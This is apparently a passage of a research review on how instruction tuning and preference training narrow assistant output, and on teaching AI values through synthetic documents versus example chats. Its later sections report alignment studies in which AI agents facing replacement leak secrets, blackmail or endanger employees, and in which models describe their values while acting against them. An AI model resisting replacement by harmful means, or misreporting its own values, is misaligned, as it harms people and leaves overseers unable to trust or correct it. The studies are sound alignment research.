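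This can happen without anything going wrong in training. If 92% of the tuning replies begin with sympathy and the rest divide evenly, the last column is what minimises the loss. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \leq \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution the training examples come from and $q$ is the model's. Both kinds of training reduce this divergence, so a model that fits its target closely has to be about as varied as the target. With too few examples, it can end up either less varied or more varied. The pair format does not cause narrow output by itself, which leaves the replies developers choose and the training that follows as the likelier causes.

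### How assistants differ from human writers

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared the style of six models with human writing. They started with 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to podcasts and television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained. The comparison covered 66 features of grammar and vocabulary from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

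The instruction-tuned models wrote dense prose full of nouns in every genre. They used present participle clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates. One type of classifier could tell the base models' text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with usually well over 90% for the tuned models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

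The task favours base models, because pretraining teaches them to continue a text. Reinhart and colleagues also attribute the difference to instruction tuning, but the finished Llama models had gone through preference training as well, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Other measurements show a difference in the same direction. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human styles best overall. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), from the same research group, reports that models match human styles better in English than in Czech, and that each differs from human style in its own way, so there is no single "AI language". But *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which even base models differed from human writers. Their versions of news articles had less varied grammar and more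 varied vocabulary than the human ones.

Assistants impose their own style even on text that already has a style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised essays that people had drafted. The revisions had 57–90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40–60% fewer pronouns. When asked for minimal edits, the models still increased the number of adjectives by 40–87%. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

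### Instruction tuning or preference training?

After instruction tuning, most assistants go through preference training. People or a judge model pick the better of two replies, and training makes similar replies more likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on these choices. InstructGPT used reinforcement learning instead, and many recent models use both.

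In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with versions from several stages of Tülu 3's training. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models chose 7 far too often, and their answers were about ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model's. The version with only instruction tuning was the least biased of the tuned models. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a smaller margin, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

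They then had the models play games in which predictable players lose. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Training | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
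| Instruction tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| With DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| With DPO and reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Instruction tuning accounts for about a fifth of the total drop in rock paper scissors for the smaller model and a third for the larger one. In hide and seek, it accounts for more than half for both models.

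West and Potts also ran small poetry contests on four topics, such as coffee and sleep, with five four-line poems from each of three 70B models. The base model wrote the poem that people judged most original in all four contests, but the fully trained models won every contest for pleasantness and three of the four for overall preference. Across the contests, people's preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, which helps explain why preference training might reduce originality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly blames "typicality bias", a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. But the poetry test had no model with instruction tuning alone, so it can't show which stage made the poems less original.

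Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separate the effects of the stages most clearly, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

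| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that used it. The data may explain why the loss came earlier in one than in the other. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning written by only two models. Instruct started from the tuned Think model and trained on 2.2 million more examples from a wider set of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety and left more for DPO to remove. However, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two versions also had different starting points.

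Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because some of the variety lost may have come from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the loss of variety remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on exact instructions. For stories, a judge model rated the tuned models' work above the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the tuned models' stories for the same prompt were much more alike in meaning. Their wording was more varied, so counting distinct phrases would not have detected the change.

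### Similar answers from different models

Assistants that learn from similar replies may also come to resemble each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, with 50 answers per request. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

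Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined answers the original team had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so the answers were more concentrated on one idea than the two groups suggest. The rest used dozens of other comparisons.

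The more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2, based on answers to unrelated requests, although they say this is only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

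Neither paper compares the models with human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human writing but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might repeat one another too. The results also come from finished assistants such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so they can't show which stage of training made the assistants alike.

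### Writing like a particular author

Imitating an author requires a model to learn how someone writes without necessarily learning what they write about. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express the difference as a formula. If $C_a$ is the distribution of things author $a$ tends to write about, and $S_a(t \mid c)$ is the probability that the author would express content $c$ as text $t$, then the author's published text follows

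$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\, dC_a(c)$$

Training a model on an author's books as raw text teaches it $T_a$, which mixes style and subject matter. Training it on pairs in which the request describes the content and the reply is the author's own passage can teach it $S_a(t \mid c)$. The user can then supply new content.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used pairs of this kind in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. In each pair, the request was for an excerpt of a given length about that content, "emulating the style and voice" of the named author, and the reply was the original passage. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author.

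The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. They and the models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words from the same descriptions of content, and the researchers kept the original passages out of the training data. For comparison, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted the task without fine-tuning, using a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then chose between human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table converts the study's odds ratios into the chance that a reader chose the machine's excerpt.

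| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text. The evidence is limited because each fine-tuned model contributed only one short excerpt and the human competitors were also imitating the authors. Still, it strongly suggests that training on pairs doesn't have to produce a recognisable house style. GPT-4o had such a style before the experiment, and fine-tuning it on more pairs, with a novelist's prose as the replies, largely removed it.

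In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on the raw text of books by ten authors, including Jane Austen and Virginia Woolf. A classifier attributed 88% of the resulting passages to the right author, compared with 69% when the model without fine-tuning had five sample passages in its prompt, and 26% when the chat version had only the author's name and an instruction. The amount of training text mattered, unlike in the study with pairs. With 5% of the usual 80,000 tokens, the classifier was right 11% of the time, about as often as guessing.

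The trained models also learned unwanted content. When a prompt called for a character's name, 61% of the names the Austen model wrote came from its training books. Leaving names out of the loss reduced this share to 45%, and the P. G. Wodehouse model's share from 50% to 23%, with little effect on style. The models also had trouble following instructions, such as requests for a story with particular elements, so the researchers merged each one with a second LoRA trained on LIMA's pairs. This restored much of that ability.

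No published study appears to have trained a model on the same author's work both as raw text and as pairs. These two studies used different models, authors and judges, so comparing them doesn't show which format captures a voice better. Neither tested a voice over more than a page or two, so they also leave untested the usual argument for raw text, which is plausibly that it keeps what pairs cut away, such as how a writer paces a chapter or returns to an image 50 pages later. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito cut their books into blocks of 256 tokens, shorter than most of the passages in the pairs.

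There is better evidence that training on pairs gives the user more control. For *Help me write a poem* (2022), Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and He turned lines of poetry into about 870,000 pairs by creating a request to fit each line. A line ending in "glory", for example, became the reply to a request for a line ending in that word. When people judged the best of five attempts at each request, the trained model met 77.6% of requests that combined constraints in new ways, compared with 55.2% for a much larger InstructGPT model given sample pairs in its prompt. A model trained only on the poems could continue a verse but would have no direct way to take such a request.

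Wang and colleagues try to make a model imitate an author's style more closely while copying less. They first have a language model rewrite each passage as plain statements of its content, and train a temporary LoRA on these statements. They use the directions in the model's internal states that this LoRA relies on most as an estimate of where the model represents content. They then train a second LoRA on the author's real text with those directions removed, so that it has to rely more on style. They report improvements in both imitation and copying over earlier methods.

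Prompting alone is still a weaker way to control style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models several samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to say, but the models still struggled to reproduce the person's style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six newer models imitate real reviewers, and the resulting reviews still clustered by the model that wrote them. Those by GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the least similar to the human reviews.

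### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is to increase the sampling temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the sympathetic opening in the earlier example falls from 0.92 to 0.63, and the other four rise to 0.09 each. The effective number of openings goes from 1.2 to 2.3, well short of the original 4.4. The other four openings stay equally likely because temperature can't restore the base model's differences in probability among them. A high temperature also makes text incoherent when it is applied to every token.

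Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this by excluding tokens that are far less likely than the top candidate. When Jiang and colleagues used it at a temperature of 2, 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that sampling methods help but leave too much to users, and that training should be part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p did not increase variety in its inventors' own tests with people, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

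They tried rewording the prompt instead, with 15 models and 12 topics. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled. Some of the gain may therefore be in wording rather than ideas.

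Asking for several answers at once can also help, since each answer can depend on the ones before it. West and Potts found that tuned models covered the numbers from 0 to 10 much more evenly when asked for ten at a time, although they repeated numbers less often than a random process would. In verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for probabilities may not help much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when the prompt just asked for many answers, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

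Part of the narrowing may depend on the chat template. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models write about a narrower range of topics and meanings inside a chat template than with a simpler prompt. This suggests that some of the base model's range remains after tuning. Karouzos and colleagues, however, conclude that changing how a model is used can't fix the problem on its own. Their main evidence is that stopping the Think models from reasoning before answering didn't restore variety, but that is a different change from removing the template.

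Developers can also change the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to a request, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting data for preference training. Skobelev and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can be enough if the data has the right variety. They trained four small instruction-tuned models on many people's answers to the same survey questions. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people did. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and training moved both towards the human level. Survey answers are short, though, and nobody collects thousands of different human replies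 to a request for something longer, such as a letter to a worried family.

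## Teaching values by description or by demonstration

Developers want an assistant to behave well even in situations that no training example covers. Instruction tuning teaches the values behind such behavior by demonstration, using prompt-response pairs in which the assistant behaves well. Some laboratories now also teach these values by description, training the model on synthetic documents about how the assistant behaves and why. This training uses the format of domain adaptation, but the documents are about the model itself or AI systems in general rather than an ordinary domain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has applied such techniques to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

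Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant to change the recorded time of a first antibiotic dose so it falls within the one-hour limit. A demonstration would show the assistant declining and offering to help write a note explaining the delay. A description could be an article about the assistant, explaining that it never falsifies records because the next doctor will rely on them.

The demonstration shows the right reply but not the motive behind it. A model that cares about patients would give this reply, but so would one that refuses every request to change a record, even to correct a mistake. If both models give the reply the same probability, training on it doesn't favour either one. The article states the motive, but training on it gives the model no practice in saying no to a nurse.

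### One set of pairs, two values

Li and colleagues tested whether documents can settle this kind of ambiguity, with a deliberately trivial example. They wrote two specifications for a model with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One explained the tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on synthetic documents about one specification, and then trained both on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences.

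The two models ended up with different values. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the chats never covered. The model trained on the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This could have happened because the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese chats, or because they directly taught it to favour cheap or American things. Li and colleagues also tested models that were trained on the documents but then had only general instruction tuning. These models expressed the values less strongly, which suggests that the chats contributed to the effect.

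*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeats the experiment on six models and measures the contribution of the combination. If $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value, the measure is

$$I = \left[T_{\text{documents, chats}} - T_{\text{chats}}\right] - \left[T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also trains on the cheese chats, and the second is their effect on a model that doesn't. If the documents change how the model interprets the chats, $I$ should be positive.

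The effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and marginally positive in one, with no clear effect in the other five. Llama showed an effect of 0.16 for the America documents and none for the affordability ones, while a Mistral model showed almost none for America and 0.20 for affordability. Three of the six models were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. The replication had only one training run per condition, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original materials. Still, the evidence that documents can shift a model's values is much stronger than the evidence that they control what it learns from ambiguous pairs.

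### Accepting replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and reads messages showing that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee.

They wrote a specification of how a model should think in such situations. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The team trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about this specification, then on single exchanges with a user in which the assistant followed it. These exchanges looked very different from the test, where the model reads emails and uses tools.

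The strongest alternative without documents was training on pairs in which the assistant reasons about the specification before it replies. The table gives the share of tests in which each model took a harmful action. The retested figures come from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which ran the released models again.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
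|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the specification | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Pairs with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then pairs with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the pairs had already removed most of the harmful behavior, and the documents improved on them by only about three points in the retest.

The benefit also depended on the number of pairs, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer pairs to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the pairs had no reasoning, but only 10 times fewer when they did. With the largest number of pairs that included reasoning, Qwen3 did almost perfectly with or without documents. Either the documents no longer helped, or the test had become too easy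 to show any remaining benefit.

### When the pairs contradict the documents

A developer's chat data will probably contain some examples that conflict with the intended values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested the effect of such examples by reversing some of the replies in the training pairs, so that the assistant acted against the specification. With 2% of the replies reversed, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. When the model was trained on the same pairs without the documents, the rate was 65%, so the documents still offered considerable protection. With 20% reversed, however, the model trained on documents reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the replies were reversed.

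The documents had less influence in a second experiment. The researchers invented a trading world in which an AI clerk assigns voyages to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, under which each voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for breaking ties. Another set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The team trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. The team then trained all the copies on the same 8,192 pairs, in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

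When the two rules later pointed to different crews, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the pair training with 164 of the pairs, or 2%, replaced by examples that favoured the opposite rule. After this change, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

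Only the few contrary pairs showed the model what to do when the rules conflict. The other 8,028 fit either rule equally well, so the loss did not penalize the model for dropping the rule in the documents. The model's earlier training also supported the invented rules less than it would support a value like honesty, so real values may hold up better.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses documents to limit what a model learns from bad pairs. The documents describe AI systems that behave unsafely only in a marked mode. The model then trains on risky advice given in that mode, which is meant to teach it the style of the advice without making it unsafe elsewhere. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, this work found that documents can influence which properties spread, but that the result is sensitive to the training set-up.

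### Reasons inside the pairs

The assistant's replies can give a model reasons, just as documents can. Kutasov and colleagues compared pairs with and without reasons in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. They first generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a chance to reach its goal by unethical means and did not take it. Training on these transcripts reduced harmful actions in similar tests only from 22% to 15%.

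They then generated new replies with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and avoid deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant made the same decisions as before but was more likely to discuss its values. This reasoning appeared in the visible reply, not in a hidden chain of thought. Training on the best version of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

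Training on transcripts that closely resemble a test can also raise a model's score without improving its behavior more broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such transcripts and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such transcripts.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a wider assessment. Claude rewrote every reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's specification for the model. Leaving out this step raised the rate of harmful actions from about 1% to 19%.

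These results make it harder to tell how much of the benefit in other experiments comes from the document format. Documents have room for explanations that most chat replies leave out, so when documents work better than bare demonstrations, some of the benefit may come from the explanations.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications of the same five rules, using the same training method and amount of training text. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed rules. Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

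### Knowing the values and acting on them

Documents seem to be a better format than chats for teaching a model what its values are supposed to be. Kutasov and colleagues took several sets of documents about Claude's constitution and turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a suitable question and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the text. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

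They suggest that chats about unfamiliar material can also teach the assistant to make up answers, as with the new facts described earlier. In their view, this risk is lower with documents because pretraining has already taught the model to absorb information from them.

However, a model can learn about a character without adopting it. After the training on documents, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

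The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar gap in 2026 while trying to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. They trained it on documents such as blog posts, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has these traits, and on chats in which the assistant displays them. To test its knowledge of the traits, they asked questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how closely the answers matched the list. Documents raised this score much more than chats did.

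But the early models trained on documents didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. The team tested behavior in situations unlike the training chats. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm his delusions. In another, an auditor model tried for five turns to make it violate a trait. Training on the chats improved results on every behavioral test. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats.

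The documents were also much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and the training often caused severe losses of ability. They suspect that starting from a pretrained model helped, because it had not yet learned chat skills that training on documents could erase. The final models showed little loss of ability, so the damage seems avoidable, though the team did not test each of its changes separately.

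The trading experiment shows that a model's statements about its values can be misleading. After training on the 2% of contrary pairs, the model with charter documents mostly chose the cheapest crew, but it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

Descriptions also did little for rules that the pairs never demonstrated. In this experiment, the documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the pairs showed the clerk applying only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

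Some of this gain came from demonstrations in the documents, including worked cases of clerks applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with general descriptions of the practice, the gain shrank in both models. In another experiment, they used documents to teach models the rules of an invented programming language, then trained the models on pairs that used only half the rules. The models used the other half less as this training went on.

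Documents can also demonstrate behavior. Kutasov and colleagues used stories in which an AI character makes good decisions and the narration explains the character's reasons. These stories show the conduct outside the assistant's turn of a chat.

### Habits that come with the pairs

A chat example demonstrates every feature of the reply, including those the developer never thought about. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on chats where the assistant did this. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

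Each of the chats was reasonable, but nearly all of them contained an unclear request followed by a clarifying question. The data had few clear requests, so the model could lower its loss by always asking, without learning to tell clear requests from unclear ones. Similarly, the team's synthetic chats contained no tool use, and the model sometimes got worse at using tools. This decline could look like good behavior in a test where the model was supposed to refuse to take an action. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped.

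The team then built a system to look for such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of the chats and lists recurring features, and another step counts them across a larger sample. Two kinds of opening sentence stood out, each in over 20% of the data: those that directly agreed or disagreed with the user's premise, and those that affirmed the user's feelings.

When they removed the chats that began by agreeing or disagreeing and retrained the model, the share of its replies that began that way fell from 52% to 41%. Doing the same with chats that began by affirming feelings reduced the share of such replies from 26% to 20%. Both habits remained common, so they probably also came from sources other than the removed chats.

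The team had suspected that affirming a user's feelings would lead the model to affirm delusions too, but removing those openings did not make it less likely to confirm the client's delusions. A score on a safety test can therefore stay the same while the manner of the replies changes. The team notes that documents have the advantage of being able to describe good conduct without giving the model a stock form for its replies.

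### A comparison on animal welfare

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the two formats directly. They trained one copy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. They trained another copy on about 2,500 pairs in which a user asks a question involving an animal and the assistant gives a compassionate answer. They tested both copies on 26 questions about animal welfare, and a judge model scored the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they discussed trade-offs or cited evidence about an animal's capacity to suffer.

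To see whether the values would last, they continued training both copies on ordinary instruction data that had nothing to do with animals.

| Further training on unrelated pairs | Trained on documents | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial difference is striking, but the first copy trained on about 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the second (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). The documents were long, while the questions in the pairs were masked, so the second copy trained only on the replies, which averaged 74 tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to the format alone.

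The scoring may have added to the difference. An answer that discusses trade-offs, evidence and long-term effects will meet more of the criteria, and a model trained on 74-token replies may not write enough to cover them. This could also explain why the second copy's score rose ten points between 2,500 and 5,000 examples that weren't about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that structural differences between the two sets of pairs were responsible.

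The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had also written the documents. In a separate comparison, documents from this model led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for documents from Grok 4 Fast and 38.4% for those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

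The paper's claims about durability conflict. The abstract states that the advantage of the documents disappears after 5,000 unrelated examples. But the list of contributions describes the gains as robust and able to survive later fine-tuning, and the conclusion calls training on documents more durable than instruction tuning. The table supports the abstract. The lead of 36.4 points shrank to 6.2 and then to 0.5, which was not statistically significant.

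A different test gives the stronger claims some support. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The first scored higher on compassion for people, both before and after further instruction tuning, although the animal documents never mentioned people. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, while studies that found more lasting effects started from base models. They suggest that the order of training may therefore affect how long values last.

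### Documents about well-behaved AI

In one of those studies, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the documents into pretraining itself. They worried that web text is full of stories and articles about dangerous AI, and that a model that learns from this text how AI systems usually behave might behave the same way when it becomes an assistant.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice and behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model had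 to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
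| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the end of base training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The models trained on good examples scored two to four points lower on average on general benchmarks. The examples also didn't protect against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful training.

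OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this on a stronger model, similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI. It then trained both copies and an unmodified one with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

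On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On seven chat tests, on topics such as deception and blackmail, good and bad documents usually led to similar results. The good documents led to better results on the blackmail test, and the bad ones did on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

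The two studies agree where they used the same questions, so much of the apparent conflict comes from how closely the tests resembled the documents. Tice and colleagues asked only two-choice questions about the kinds of scenarios the documents describe. Even the questions they held out when generating the documents came from the same literature on AI risk and had the same form.

The later training also differed. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, while the effects in the OpenAI study tended to fade during the reasoning training. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to teach harmless behavior. An effect may be more likely to last when later training rewards the same values than when it rewards only correct answers.

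The amount of text is a less likely explanation. Tice and colleagues also got a large effect by adding 500 million tokens of documents at the end, not much more than the 340 million in the OpenAI study. But they mixed these documents with an equal amount of earlier training text, while OpenAI used the documents alone. The OpenAI model also chose well much more often without any extra documents, which left less room for improvement.

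The content of the documents may matter too. Tice and colleagues used documents that describe various AI characters in fictional scenarios. Anthropic's documents also describe Claude and its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with a large collection of these documents and positive stories. Brazilek and Tidmarsh similarly found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI.

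Oddly, after the later training, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. In the OpenAI study, too, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well on every chat test as those trained without any. Training on text about misbehaving AI may help a model recognize misbehavior and so learn to avoid it, but neither team tested this explanation.

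### Early or late in training

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a reason to start during pretraining, even though adding documents later may work and would avoid the cost of a new pretraining run. The team had a language model write first-person comments on ordinary pretraining documents, in line with a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and the team inserted them into about 10% of the documents, each after a marker for the assistant. The model thus learned about the world from the documents and what the assistant thinks about it from the comments.

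They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model's data included the comments throughout pretraining, while another's included them only in the last stage. Both models had the same total set of tokens counted toward the loss and the same chat training afterward.

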